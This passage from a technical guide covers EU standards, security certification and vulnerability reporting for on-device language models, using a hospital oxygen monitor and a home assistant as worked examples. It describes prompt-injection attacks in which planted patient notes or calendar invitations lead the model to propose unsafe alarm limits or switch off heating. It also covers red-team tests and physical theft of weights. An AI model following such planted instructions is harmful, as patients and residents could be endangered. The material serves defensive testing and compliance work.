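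For the monitor, the circumstances include the ward, the people who can write in a patient's record and the tools the model can use. The vulnerability is that the model may follow instructions in notes. The threat is that an outside writer plants such an instruction, and the risk combines the likelihood and severity of harm to a patient. Separate entries are useful because a change may affect only one of them. If the hospital stops patients from adding text, the threat becomes less likely but the model is just as vulnerable.

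The clause on measures covers the five problems in Article 15(5), from data poisoning to model flaws. For each one, it has headings for preventing, detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling an attack. Against planted notes, the maker might enter the following:

- **Prevent:** the software marks notes as data before the model reads them.
- **Detect:** the monitor logs every proposal outside the permitted range.
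- **Respond:** the application rejects the proposal and tells the nurse.
- **Resolve:** staff remove the note and find out how it got into the record.
- **Control:** the range check limits the harm from attacks that nobody has noticed.

The draft gives threats to generative models their own heading but covers them in only about a page, compared with about 11 pages for the five named problems. It defines direct and indirect prompt injection, which Article 15(5) doesn't name. It also extends data poisoning to data that a model uses while running, so a planted note could count as either data poisoning or prompt injection. The maker should describe the finding once and refer to it wherever else it applies.

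The testing clause has separate headings for poisoning, adversarial attacks, confidentiality, exploitation of the model and red-team testing, in which testers act as attackers. One heading covers assumptions about what the attacker knows, and the entry for the monitor would state that the attacker has the public base model and a description of the defences. The section on acceptance criteria is less than a page long, so it is unlikely to contain pass marks for particular products.

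CEN-CENELEC opened the enquiry on prEN 18282, a round of comments and national voting, on 7 May 2026 and planned to publish the standard in January 2027. The enquiry ran from 15 May to 14 July in Lithuania. A factsheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité still lists prEN 18282 as under development and EN 18286 as published.

The standard could be published without major corrections. CEN and CENELEC can skip the final vote on an AI Act standard if the enquiry is positive, according to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). They would then leave comments from the enquiry for the next version. A manufacturer who spots a problem in the draft may therefore still find it in the first published edition.

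EN 18286 offers a rough guide to when prEN 18282 might be cited. Its enquiry closed on 22 January 2026, according to Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, and CEN-CENELEC closed a formal vote on it in June. The Commission announced the citation of EN 18286 about nine months after the enquiry ended. At the same pace, it would cite prEN 18282 around April 2027, more than a year before the high-risk rules apply to the monitor. The maker can organise its file around the draft now, but shouldn't claim conformity with it.

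### When a technique does not fit on the device

The draft's third principle allows a maker to use an alternative measure when a technique is "not reasonably attainable", if the maker justifies the choice in the technical documentation. Makers of small devices will often need this allowance.

Suppose the monitor has 4 GB of memory. The model takes up 1.5 GB and the operating system and background programs about 1 GB, which leaves 1.5 GB. An 8-billion-parameter filter needs about 4 GB at 4 bits per parameter, so it can't run beside the model. A 1-billion-parameter filter needs 0.5 GB and might fit. The maker can therefore justify leaving out the large filter, but it can't dismiss all filters by citing limited hardware.

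A good justification includes measurements from the device. For the small filter, the maker would record how much memory is left when the device processes the longest permitted notes, how much delay the filter adds, and how much it changes the attack success rate. If the filter slows the alarms or barely reduces successful attacks, the maker has a reason to rely on the range check instead. The maker would then add the range check's test results and describe the harm it doesn't prevent, such as misleading summaries.

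It is less clear whether a maker can use cost as a justification. The principle refers to techniques that are not equally mature or available for every type of system and context, but it doesn't mention price. EN 304 223 does let system operators consider the cost of a control. An assessor could fairly ask why the maker of a new monitor didn't install more memory. The cost argument is stronger for monitors already in hospitals, because the maker can't easily change their memory.

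### Copying weights from flash memory

Copying the monitor's adapter from its flash memory steals part of the model, but prEN 18282 may not cover this theft. The draft's definition of a confidentiality attack includes extracting model parameters, but a note to the definition describes these attacks as exploiting "observable system outputs, responses, or interfaces". Training an imitation on the model's answers clearly fits that description, while reading a storage chip fits only if an assessor counts the chip's connections as an interface.

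The draft also leaves conventional cybersecurity to other standards. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the German entry for the project, confirms this limit. If the maker tested only for the attacks in prEN 18282, it could spend days testing imitation attacks and never check whether the adapter is readable in an update package. The final text may settle the standard's scope, because its Annex ZA will list the parts of the AI Act that the standard is meant to cover. The presumption of conformity won't extend beyond those parts.

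Other standards could cover the theft, but they differ for the two devices:

| Standard | Device | How it could help |
|---|---|---|
| EN 304 223 | Both | Requires proportionate protection for confidential weights, but gives no presumption of conformity |
| EN 18031 | Home assistant | Covers secure storage under the radio equipment rules |
| Cyber Resilience Act standards | Home assistant | Will cover the security of the whole product |
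| IEC 81001-5-1 | Monitor | Covers security work throughout the life of health software |
| IEC TR 60601-4-5 | Monitor | Gives technical security specifications for medical devices, which can include protection of stored data |

The standards for the Cyber Resilience Act are at an early stage. According to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*, the first was published on 18 November 2026 and contains general principles for many kinds of product. More than 30 are in preparation, and those for particular products will contain the detailed requirements. In August, Poireault (2026) reported in *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support EU CRA* that ETSI had begun the approval process for its share of the standards.

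The monitor can't rely on those standards for legal conformity because the act excludes medical devices. Its maker should file the storage test under medical device security and refer to it in the AI file, so that a notified body that reads only the AI file knows the test exists.

### One finding in the monitor's conformity file

Suppose the maker narrows the permitted range after the failed test of the alarm-limit tool, then tests again. The extract shows how the maker could record the finding under both documents.

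| Step | Entry in the file | prEN 18282 | EN 304 223 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumstances | The model reads notes, forms and labels that outsiders can write. It can propose oxygen alarm limits, which a nurse confirms. Hashes identify the build. | Clause 6 | 5.2.1-1 |
| Vulnerability | The model sometimes follows instructions in the text it summarises. | Clause 7 | 5.1.3-1 |
| Threat | An outside writer plants text that makes the model propose a limit below 90%. | Clause 8 | 5.1.3-1 |
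| Risk | A nurse confirms the limit, and the alarm sounds too late for a deteriorating patient. | Clause 9 | 5.1.3-1 |
| Pass mark | No proposal below 90%, or below a limit set by a doctor, reaches the screen. | Clause 11.9 | None |
| First test | The model makes 30 forbidden requests in 200 attempts. The code rejects 26 and four reach the nurse. **Fail.** | Clause 11.5 | 5.2.5-1 |
| Measure | The code accepts 90–95% instead of 88–95%, and nothing below a doctor's limit. | Clause 10.6 | 5.1.2-2 |
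| Second test | The model again makes 30 forbidden requests, and the code rejects them all. Direct calls with every whole number from 0 to 100 succeed only from 90 to 95, or only for 94 and 95 when a doctor has set 94%. Two named testers with ten days and a copy of the model can't get a lower limit onto the screen. **Pass.** | Clauses 11.5 and 11.8 | 5.2.5-1 and 5.2.5-2.1 |
| Remaining risk | A misleading summary could persuade a nurse to lower the limit by hand. Planted text could also raise a limit to 95% and cause false alarms. | Clauses 9.3 and 12.5 | 5.1.3-2 |
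| Instruction for use | "Check the patient's readings before you confirm or change an alarm limit. Text in the record can make the summary or the proposed limit wrong." | Clause 12.7 | 5.3.1-2.1 |

The maker should keep the failed test in the file, so that later developers can see why the range check has to stay.

The remaining risks need their own entries. To measure false alarms, the maker could count how often planted text raises a limit without a clinical reason. To test the effect of summaries, it could ask nurses to review simulated patients with accurate and misleading summaries, then compare the limits they set. Until it has those results, the maker should describe the risks in the file as unmeasured rather than low.

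The instruction for use wouldn't have made the first version acceptable. EU medical device law puts safe design and protective measures ahead of warnings, and a nurse on a busy ward may not remember a sentence from the manual. The maker could show the same warning beside the confirmation button, where it is more likely to help.

Each entry should also link to the evidence behind it. For the second test, that evidence is the planted texts, the recorded model inputs, the tool calls, the screen output and the build hash. An assessor could then pick one of the 30 requests and follow it from the note to the rejected call.

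### What ISO/IEC 27090 and NIST add

ISO/IEC 27090 is international guidance on security threats to AI systems. In May 2026, prEN 18282 cited it as a Draft International Standard, a late stage before publication, and based its definition of data poisoning on it. For a maker that sells in several countries, ISO/IEC 27090 is likely to be most useful as a common set of names for threats and countermeasures. Following it doesn't give a presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

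NIST's guidance is voluntary. Its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework helps a company organise its work on AI risks. A maker should take attack names from the 2025 edition of NIST's attack taxonomy and note that EN 304 223 refers to the 2023 edition.

Two other NIST documents deal more directly with building and protecting AI systems. SP 800-218A, from July 2024, adds practices for generative AI to NIST's guidance on secure software development. A preliminary draft of the Cyber AI Profile, from December 2025, applies NIST's general cybersecurity framework to AI. Both could help the monitor's maker explain its development process to the FDA, but neither replaces the penetration test report.

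### Can a weak product meet a process standard?

A maker could meet the main testing requirement in EN 304 223 and still sell a weak product. Provision 5.2.5-1 requires a security assessment before release but doesn't require a particular result. For example, the maker could send the model ten fixed prompts, record that three attacks succeeded and explain why it accepted the risk. A hospital buyer who saw "tested under EN 304 223" in a brochure might assume that the attacks had failed.

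Provision 5.1.2-2 does concern the outcome, because it requires makers to ensure that their systems are designed to withstand adversarial attacks. No language model withstands every prompt injection, so assessors have to decide how much resistance is enough.

There are good reasons not to set one maximum attack success rate in a standard for every kind of product. A 2% success rate might be tolerable for an attack that changes the heating by one degree, but not for one that delays a patient's alarm. Makers could also tune their products to pass a fixed set of attack tests without making the products much safer. A process standard at least requires the maker to write down the threats it considered, its tests and its reasons, which an assessor can then challenge.

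This defence is convincing for attack success rates, but less so for safeguards in ordinary code. A standard could require an application to reject every value outside its stated range, and an assessor could check the monitor's rule with 101 calls. Such requirements would fit well in prEN 18282, whose scope includes "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure is adequate.

In the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called for more openness in how standards bodies develop those criteria. This would help outsiders find weak criteria before they gain legal force. Even with better criteria, an assessor has to be willing to reject a complete and well-written file if its test results are poor.

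## Using hardware and product security certificates

The monitor's maker can support part of its conformity file with certificates that other companies already hold. If a laboratory has tested how the processor starts up and stores keys, the maker can cite that result instead of paying for the same tests again. But the maker has to know what the processor's certificate doesn't cover, such as the model's answers.

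### How products get certificates

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products. The EU applies it through a voluntary scheme called EUCC, which the European Commission describes as suitable for products such as firewalls, routers and biometric systems. The process has three steps:

1. The maker writes a security target, a document that defines the product and the security claims it makes.
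2. An accredited laboratory examines the documents and tests the product, including by attacking it.
3. A certification body reviews the results and issues the certificate.

Makers can base their security target on a protection profile, a ready-made set of claims for one kind of product. They can also write the claims themselves, according to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. A chip can therefore have a valid certificate that doesn't cover memory encryption, so the monitor's maker should read the chip's security target before relying on its certificate.

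EUCC has two assurance levels, substantial and high. For the high level, a national authority must also authorise the laboratory and the certification body. EUCC certificates have been available since February 2025. The certification body atsec reports that the EU's older national schemes had to stop issuing new certificates at the start of March 2026.

SESIP is a lighter evaluation method, based on Common Criteria, for chips, operating systems and other parts of connected devices. The industry association GlobalPlatform runs it, and it is also a European standard. GlobalPlatform's *Why SESIP?* (2026) describes five levels, from a self-assessment at SESIP1 to resistance against highly capable attackers at SESIP5. According to iTeh Standards' *EN 17927:2023* (2023), every evaluation must consider a remote attacker, but covering physical access is optional. A SESIP certificate may therefore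 provide no evidence of resistance to an attacker who has the device on a workbench.

PSA Certified covers a chip's root of trust, the small set of hardware and firmware that the rest of the device relies on. GlobalPlatform took over the scheme in September 2025 and is aligning it with SESIP. PSA Certified has issued almost 300 certificates to more than 100 companies.

IEC 62443 is a series of standards for industrial control systems. Part 4-1 covers how a supplier develops its products, and Part 4-2 sets technical requirements for components, including embedded devices such as controllers. Its four security levels are based on the attacker's means, resources, skill and motivation rather than on a points score. IEC TR 60601-4-5 adapts Part 4-2 to medical devices, so the series is also relevant to the monitor. GlobalPlatform publishes tables that map SESIP requirements to Part 4-2 and EN 18031,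 so the same chip certificate could support both an industrial controller and the home assistant.

### Scoring an attack

Attack potential is a score for the time, skill, knowledge, access and equipment that an attack needs. The current points table for chips is in ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), and PSA Certified uses nearly the same one. The evaluator scores two phases of the attack, identification and exploitation, and adds the scores. Identification is the work of developing the attack and showing that it succeeds. Exploitation is the work of repeating it on another unit with the first attacker's instructions. GlobalPlatform (2026) notes that the general Common Criteria method doesn't separate these phases, so a report should name the table it used.

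An attacker who wants the monitor's model and adapter can copy the files with ordinary tools from a development board with an open debug port, a connection that engineers use to read and control a chip. On a chip that encrypts its memory, the attacker has to open the chip and use a laser to disturb the check that guards the key. The choices in this example are illustrative, but the points come from ENISA's table.

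| Factor | Debug port, identification | Debug port, exploitation | Encrypted memory, identification | Encrypted memory, exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Under a day: 1 | Under an hour: 0 | Over a month: 5 | Under a week: 4 |
| Expertise | Proficient: 2 | Layman: 0 | Expert: 5 | Proficient: 2 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public: 0 | Public: 0 | Restricted: 2 | Public: 0 |
| Units needed | Under 10: 0 | Under 10: 0 | Under 30: 1 | Under 10: 0 |
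| Equipment | Standard: 1 | Standard: 2 | Specialised: 3 | Specialised: 4 |
| **Subtotal** | **4** | **2** | **16** | **10** |

The debug port attack scores 6 and the laser attack 26. GlobalPlatform's *PSA Certified Attack Methods* (2025) also scores an open debug port below 10 and treats it as an automatic failure. It scores reading a storage key from an external flash chip at 13 and probing external memory at 21. Encryption therefore adds little protection if the maker leaves the key in readable flash.

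The cheapest attack that works determines how much resistance the maker can claim.

| Score of the cheapest successful attack | Resistance | SESIP level | Highest PSA Certified level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | No rating | None above SESIP1 | None above Level 1 |
| 16–20 | Basic | SESIP2 | Level 2 |
| 21–24 | Enhanced-Basic | SESIP3 | Level 3 |
| 25–30 | Moderate | SESIP4 | Level 4 |
| 31 or more | High | SESIP5 | Level 4 |

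If the laser attack is the lowest-scoring attack that works, the chip can claim Moderate resistance. In practice, the maker chooses a level first, and the laboratory looks for attacks within that level's range. PSA Certified Level 3, for example, covers attacks that score up to 20. The product fails if any attack in that range succeeds, even if it resists more difficult ones.

That claim would be misleading for the adapter, because every monitor contains the same one. Under ENISA's rules, exploitation earns no points if the first attack reveals a secret that all units share, such as a master key. By the same reasoning, the laser attack on the adapter scores only 16, and the resistance drops from Moderate to Basic. Similarly, in one of GlobalPlatform's own examples, opening a chip and probing its internal flash scores 30, which is beyond Level 4, but the attack comes back into scope for Levels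 3 and 4 if it reveals a shared secret.

Public weights can lower the score further. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Embedded Neural Networks* (Méndez Real and Salvador, 2021) describes attacks that begin with measurements on an identical device whose secrets the attacker knows. ENISA's table adds as many as 9 points if the maker guards such devices closely. The monitor's maker could hardly claim those points, because an attacker who can buy the monitor's processor on a development board can load the public base model and practise on its known weights.

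Evaluators can also reach different scores for the same attack. GlobalPlatform gives 20 points to an attack that briefly disturbs the power supply of each target device, and counts the equipment as specialised. ENISA classifies electrical glitching equipment as standard in its list of tools, which would reduce the score to 16. Both scores fall in the Basic band, but a four-point difference could change the result for another attack. The evaluator should record the reason for each choice so that the maker and the certification body can challenge it.

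### Building the monitor on a certified chip

Composition means using the certificate for one part of a product when evaluating the whole product. ENISA estimates that testing a new chip at the highest level takes about three person-months, and that testing a product built on a certified chip takes one to three person-months.

The chip's security target lists conditions that the next layer has to meet. For the monitor, these might include disabling the debug port and loading keys by a set procedure. The monitor's maker has to meet each condition or pass it on, for example by telling the hospital to keep the device in a supervised area. If nobody meets a condition, the certificate no longer supports the claim that depends on it.

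Under SESIP, the combined product normally gets the level of its weakest part. A monitor with a SESIP3 chip and a SESIP2 operating system would get SESIP2, unless the maker can justify a higher level. The maker can also claim different levels for different functions, such as SESIP3 for key storage and SESIP2 for everything else, if the security target clearly separates them.

An evaluation can leave out a component that the chip's security claims depend on. GlobalPlatform gives the example of a cryptographic accelerator. On the monitor, the component likely to be left out is the accelerator that runs the model. Before claiming that the chip protects the weights, the maker should check the diagram in the chip's security target to see whether the evaluation covered this accelerator. It should also check for the memory chip that holds the model file, because a 1.5 GB file will rarely fit inside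 the processor. GlobalPlatform's *SESIP Profile for Secure External Memories* (2024) covers evaluations of such chips at SESIP2, SESIP3 and SESIP5.

| Property | What a chip certificate can cover | What the monitor's maker still has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Secure boot | The chip starts only signed software | The signature check extends to the model, adapter and settings |
| Key storage | Ordinary software can't read the key | The key protects the adapter, and no readable copy remains elsewhere |
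| Isolation | Other programs can't read protected memory | The model runs inside the protected area, including its work on the accelerator |
| Secure update | The chip rejects old firmware | The device also rejects old models and adapters |
| Resistance to prompt injection | Nothing | Results of attacks on the finished monitor |
| Behaviour after quantization | Nothing | Results for the 4-bit build |
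| Patient data in the adapter | Nothing | Results of the invented-patient test |

Isolation claims in security certificates are easy to misread. PSA Certified evaluators assume that an attacker can already run code in the ordinary part of the device, outside the protected area, so gaining that access adds no points to an attack's difficulty score. If the monitor's model runs in the ordinary part, as most do, the evaluators have assumed that an attacker may already control the software around it.

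Stronger isolation for models is becoming available. Google has obtained a SESIP5 certificate for pKVM, the Android software that keeps protected programs separate from the rest of the device. It presents pKVM as a foundation for AI that handles very personal data. A model running under pKVM would be better protected from other programs, but it could still follow an instruction planted in a calendar invitation.

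### Why model behaviour fits these schemes badly

A security claim has to be precise enough for a laboratory to find a counterexample. "The chip starts only software signed with this key" is precise enough, because the laboratory can change one bit of the software and see whether the chip still starts it. "The model resists prompt injection" is too vague, because nobody has listed the inputs the claim covers or defined a wrong answer for each. The maker could claim instead that the model never proposes a limit below 90%, but the earlier tests disproved that.

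A certificate also applies to a fixed version. For example, one old smartcard certificate in the sec-certs database is valid only for the version the laboratory evaluated. A smartcard maker might leave its software unchanged for years, but the monitor's maker may want to retune the adapter every few months. EUCC and SESIP both have shorter procedures for changed products. These work best when the maker can show which parts a change affects, but retuning can affect any answer the model gives.

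The schemes can rate attacks that depend on chance, but a language model would do poorly under them. GlobalPlatform tells evaluators to count the time needed for a 50% chance of success. If each planted instruction has an independent 2% chance of working, an attacker needs 35 attempts, which take less than 12 minutes on the monitor and add no points for time. The attack would score about 5 in total for an attacker with moderate skill and standard equipment. If the maker cut the success rate to 0.05%, the attempts would take 7.7 hours and the score would rise to 9, still below the 16 points needed for Basic resistance.

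A forty-fold improvement would matter greatly to a hospital, but the product would fail at both rates. The scoring suits a lock, which an attacker either opens or doesn't, but it can't represent a claim that fewer than 1% of planted instructions succeed. This is a good reason to report the model's attack success rates and pass marks separately from the chip's resistance level.

### Attempts to extend certification to AI

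Existing schemes have mostly moved towards protecting the hardware and software around a model. The documents listed in ENISA's *EUCC Certification Scheme* cover two technical domains: smartcards and similar devices, and hardware in protective enclosures. The EU's December 2025 amendment added rules on product series and updated the evaluation methods, but created no domain for AI. GlobalPlatform's May 2026 list of SESIP profiles included a medical one, for connected diabetes devices, but none for AI models.

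Cadzow (2025), in *A view from ETSI TC SAI*, lists a planned ETSI specification of security requirements for the layer between the chip and the model, meaning the computing platforms that run AI applications. A laboratory could test a platform against such requirements, although the specification is not itself a certification scheme. Cadzow, who chairs ETSI's committee on securing AI, also warns that checking integrity will be harder for AI because the data keeps changing.

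In 2021, Dumont and colleagues, who research embedded machine learning, noted that smartcard certification already included physical attacks, and called on AI and hardware security specialists to work together on neural networks. Much of the smartcard laboratories' equipment would suit that work, because the lasers they use to disturb a key check can also disturb a network's weights.

None of these efforts has produced a certificate for the behaviour of a language model. Such a certificate is still possible without a protection profile, because a maker can write its own claims under EUCC.

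### Extending the existing schemes or creating a new one

The argument for extending the existing schemes is that they are already flexible. SESIP has a general-purpose requirement for security features that its catalogue doesn't cover. The monitor's maker could use it to claim that the application rejects every oxygen limit below 90% or below the limit a doctor has set, and a laboratory could test that claim completely. The schemes also have trained evaluators, including 11 SESIP laboratories, and a set way to pass conditions from one layer to the next, so the model's supplier could state, for example, that the application must check every tool request.

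Supporters of a separate AI scheme can point out that such claims do not cover the hardest problem, misleading summaries. Testing for misleading summaries takes clinicians, secret sets of attacks and statistics, while the skills ENISA lists for chip attackers include cryptography, fault injection and reverse engineering. The points table also reflects decades of experience with smartcards. A points table for prompt injection would have much less experience behind it, since Cadzow recalls that there was no common understanding of what counted as an attack on AI when ETSI began its AI security work.

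A separate scheme would also create problems, because the maker would pay for two evaluations and each laboratory might assume that the other had tested the connection between the model and the device. Both could easily fail to test for the theft of an adapter from flash memory, as may also happen under prEN 18282.

It is probably better to divide the evaluation between code and behaviour. Existing schemes can already cover claims about signatures, keys, isolation and range checks, so there is little reason to duplicate them. Results for summaries and refusals need to include a measured rate, the build tested and a description of the attackers. Until a scheme exists for such results, the monitor's manufacturer should name the certified part in its brochure. "Contains a SESIP3-certified processor" is accurate, but "SESIP3-certified AI monitor" would lead a hospital to believe that a laboratory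 had tested the summaries.

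## Retesting after updates and reporting vulnerabilities

The results in the monitor's conformity file apply to one build. With each new release, the maker has to decide which results still hold, which tests to repeat and whom to inform. If someone publishes a new attack on the base model, the maker may also have to act even though the product hasn't changed.

### Which results a change invalidates

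When part of the build changes, the results of every test that depended on that part are in doubt. The evaluator's notes list these dependencies for each test. The table is a starting point for the monitor.

| Change | Tests to repeat | Results that normally still hold | Assessor to inform |
|---|---|---|---|
| New system prompt | Injection, jailbreaks, prompt extraction and ordinary tasks | Storage, side channels, tampering and file loading | Usually none, but the maker records the change |
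| New adapter | All tests of the model's answers, the comparison of 16-bit and 4-bit builds, and the invented-patient test | Key storage, signature checks and file loading | Notified body; FDA unless an authorised change plan covers it |
| Another quantization format | All tests of the model's answers on the device, plus memory, speed and bit flips | Key storage and the range check in the application | Notified body; FDA unless an authorised change plan covers it |
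| New inference software | Vulnerability records, fuzzing, leftover user data, alarm timing and a sample of attacks | Key storage and the range check | Notified body and FDA if safety or performance could change |
| New base model | Everything except tests of unchanged hardware and application code | Debug port, key storage and signature checks | Notified body and FDA, probably for a new assessment |
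| New tool or permission | Threat table, legal classification, injection tests and application code | Storage and side channels | Everyone who assessed the product |

New inference software can change the model's answers and introduce new flaws. The evaluator can start by running 50 attacks from the full set on the device, then run the full set if any outcome differs from the previous version's.

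Generating the answers for the alarm-limit test plan takes just over three hours. Rerunning it overnight takes less effort than arguing that one new line in the system prompt is harmless. The work that took two skilled testers ten days is harder to repeat. If the maker retuned the adapter four times a year and repeated that work each time, it would pay for 80 tester-days a year, which is a good reason to retune less often.

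ETSI's standard EN 304 223 recommends treating a major update as a new version of the model and repeating security testing, but it doesn't define "major". A reasonable definition would cover any change to the weights, the base model or what the model can read and do. Under that definition a new system prompt would be a minor update, but the standard still requires the maker to address any risks that a changed setting creates. It also recommends keeping a log of prompt changes and giving operators early access to new models. A hospital could use that access to try a new adapter on one monitor before installing it on every monitor in the ward.

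Test sets also go out of date even when the product doesn't change. The European Commission adopted its final guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act on 27 July 2026. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), under the guidance makers should test regularly throughout the support period and review whether new threats call for new tests. Running the same 200 attacks every year without that review would not be enough.

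### When an update needs a new assessment

Under the AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, meaning one that the maker did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The act exempts changes that the maker determined in advance and described in the technical documentation, but this exemption is written for systems that continue to learn after sale.

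The monitor's maker retunes it and sends out a new adapter, rather than having it learn on the ward. Planned retuning probably still doesn't require a new assessment, since the general definition covers only unplanned changes. The maker should ask its notified body to confirm this before relying on it.

US law has a more developed version of the same idea. The FDA can authorise a predetermined change control plan along with the device, and the maker can then release changes that follow the plan without a new submission. FDA guidance asks for a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The monitor's plan might contain these entries:

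- **Change:** retune the adapter up to twice a year on notes from the same kinds of ward, with the same base model, 4-bit format and tools.
- **Protocol:** run the existing attacks and 200 new ones, repeat the invented-patient test and have clinicians review the summaries.
- **Limit:** cancel the release if any alarm limit below the permitted range reaches the screen, or if summaries leave out dangerous readings more often than the plan allows.

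A new base model would hardly fit, because the maker can't assess the risks of a model it hasn't chosen yet. Adding treatment advice wouldn't fit either, because changes have to stay within the device's intended use.

The Cyber Resilience Act has its own definition of substantial modification, which will matter for the home assistant from December 2027. The European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026), published as a draft in March, bases this classification on how a change affects risk and purpose, whatever its size. In one example, adding a "remember me" login is substantial because it stores tokens that an attacker could steal, a risk the maker hadn't considered. In another, giving a monitoring system automatic control of machines isn't substantial because the original risk assessment covered that change.

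The draft suggests asking whether an update creates new routes for threats, enables new attacks, or changes the likelihood or impact of known ones. For example, if a new 4-bit format doubles the success rate of planted instructions, it makes a known attack more likely, so the maker would have to reassess the risk even though the assistant has no new features. After a substantial modification, the maker can reuse test results for the unaffected parts.

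All three laws make planned changes easier than unplanned ones. The maker of a product sold in both markets can therefore write one change plan, with tests and limits for each change, and adapt it to each assessor's format.

### What makers have to report under the Cyber Resilience Act

Since 11 September 2026, the home assistant's maker has had to report any actively exploited vulnerability in its product and any severe incident that affects the product's security, such as an attacker putting malicious code into the maker's update channel. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page lists the deadlines, and the law firm Addleshaw Goddard describes what the first two reports should contain.

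| Report | Deadline for an exploited vulnerability | Deadline for a severe incident | Main content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after becoming aware | 24 hours after becoming aware | The kind of event and the EU countries where the product is available |
| Notification | 72 hours after becoming aware | 72 hours after becoming aware | A description, and the measures taken or planned |
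| Final report | 14 days after a corrective or mitigating measure is available | One month after the 72-hour notification | Severity, impact, likely cause and measures |

The maker submits each report once, through a platform run by ENISA. The platform sends it to ENISA and to the computer security incident response team (CSIRT) in the country where the maker has its main establishment. The maker also has to inform affected users, but it doesn't have to publish details that would help other attackers. Fines for failing to report can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

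Under the Commission's guidance, a maker becomes aware when a prompt initial assessment gives it a reasonable degree of certainty. Suppose a customer writes on Monday that the heating went off after a strange calendar invitation arrived. At 3 p.m. on Tuesday, the maker's engineers confirm from the assistant's log that the invitation caused it, so the early warning is due by 3 p.m. on Wednesday and the notification by 3 p.m. on Friday. If the maker releases a fix on 1 March, the final report is due by 15 March. According to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026), the platform did not record the time of awareness when it opened, so the maker should keep its own record of when and how it reached its conclusion.

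The reporting duty also covers products that went on sale before the act and products that the maker no longer supports. The monitor is outside the act, so if a planted instruction delays an alarm and seriously harms a patient, its maker has to report it under medical device law. In the EU the general deadline is 15 days, with shorter ones for deaths and serious threats to public health. The usual US deadline is 30 days.

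### A published attack on the base model

Suppose a researcher publishes wording that makes the public base model follow instructions hidden in documents. The home assistant uses that model unchanged, so the assistant's maker has to determine whether the attack is a vulnerability in the assistant, whether anyone is exploiting it, and how it could be fixed.

The act defines a vulnerability as a "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" of a product that a cyber threat can exploit, as quoted in Springlex's *Recital 2 Purpose of this regulation*. A test on the current build will usually show whether the published attack meets this definition. The evaluator puts the attack text in a calendar invitation, asks the assistant about the day's meetings and checks whether the heating turns off. If it does, the assistant has a vulnerability. If the model requests the change but the application rejects it, the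 model has a weakness, but the attacker hasn't gained control of the heating. The evaluator should still try other wordings and other tools before closing the case.

Jailbreaks are harder to classify. An owner who gets the assistant to write something it should refuse hasn't gained access to anyone's data or devices. But the word "susceptibility" is broad, and the case for calling a jailbreak a vulnerability is stronger if the maker advertises the assistant as safe for children. The Commission's draft has no section on language models, and Orrick reports that the Commission may cover the overlap with the AI Act in later guidance. Until then, the maker should write down its reasoning and handle any jailbreak that can harm someone other than the user.

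It is also unclear whether the base model is a component under the act, because the act defines software as computer code and weights are numbers. This mainly affects the duty, which applies from December 2027, to report flaws to whoever maintains a component. Either way, the maker remains responsible for the finished assistant, and telling the model's publisher about the flaw takes very little effort.

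According to Springlex's *Article 14 Reporting obligations of manufacturers*, a vulnerability legally counts as actively exploited only if reliable evidence shows that someone with malicious intent has used it against a system whose owner had not agreed to this. A published attack with no observed exploitation therefore doesn't qualify. Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, takes the same view, according to the testing company SCHUTZWERK's *The new CRA guidance in practice* (2026). The test would also exclude an owner jailbreaking their own assistant.

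| What the maker learns | Does it have to report? |
|---|---|
| A researcher published the attack and tested it on their own device | No, but it can report voluntarily |
| Criminals used the attack on another company's assistant with the same base model | No, unless someone has also exploited it in this maker's assistant |
| A stranger's invitation turned off a customer's heating | Yes |
| The maker's own testers turned off the heating in the laboratory | No, but the maker now knows about the vulnerability |

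If the base model counts as a third-party component, the second row follows the final guidance on such components, as Addleshaw Goddard describes it. The fourth row matters because, from December 2027, makers must not place products with known exploitable vulnerabilities on the market. Under the Commission's draft, a vulnerability is known if the maker's own tests found it. The draft rule also applies to each unit, so assistants that leave the factory after the test would have to comply.

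Read strictly, that rule could stop the sale of any device with a language model, since no model resists every injection. The draft avoids this by making the duty depend on risk. The maker considers how severe and exploitable the flaw is under practical conditions, then decides whether to fix it before sale. A maker whose code limits what an injected instruction can do is in a much better position than one that relies only on a low attack success rate.

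A patch doesn't have to remove the flaw from the weights. The Commission's FAQ accepts other remedies, including configuration advice and workarounds, according to Sorena AI's *EU Cyber Resilience Act FAQ Security Updates vs Functionality Updates*. The home assistant's maker could choose among these:

- **Block the published wording.** This takes an hour, but attackers can rephrase the text.
- **Separate reading from acting.** The model call that reads invitations gets no access to tools, so an instruction in an invitation can't reach the heating directly. The answer it reads out can still be wrong.
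- **Require confirmation or a PIN.** Ordinary code asks the resident before it changes the heating, which makes the assistant less convenient.
- **Turn the tool off.** This works at once and gives the maker time to build something better.

The maker could release the first of these the same day, but it should rely on one of the other three. After the fix, the evaluator runs the published attack, reworded versions of it and a set of ordinary requests.

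A security update is generally not a substantial modification, but some fixes for injection would be. The final guidance gives major changes to data flows as an example of what can turn an update into one. If the maker sent every invitation to a filter on its own server, it would be making such a change, because private calendar entries would leave the home for the first time. A local fix is therefore preferable, even if the server's filter works better.

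The same published attack may work on the monitor, although the tuning could have changed the result. The monitor's maker runs the equivalent test with planted notes. If the maker can't remove the problem, EN 304 223 requires it to tell the hospital, which has to tell the nurses. The warning might be that summaries are unreliable for patients whose records contain text from the online admission form.

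### Devices that the maker cannot patch or watch

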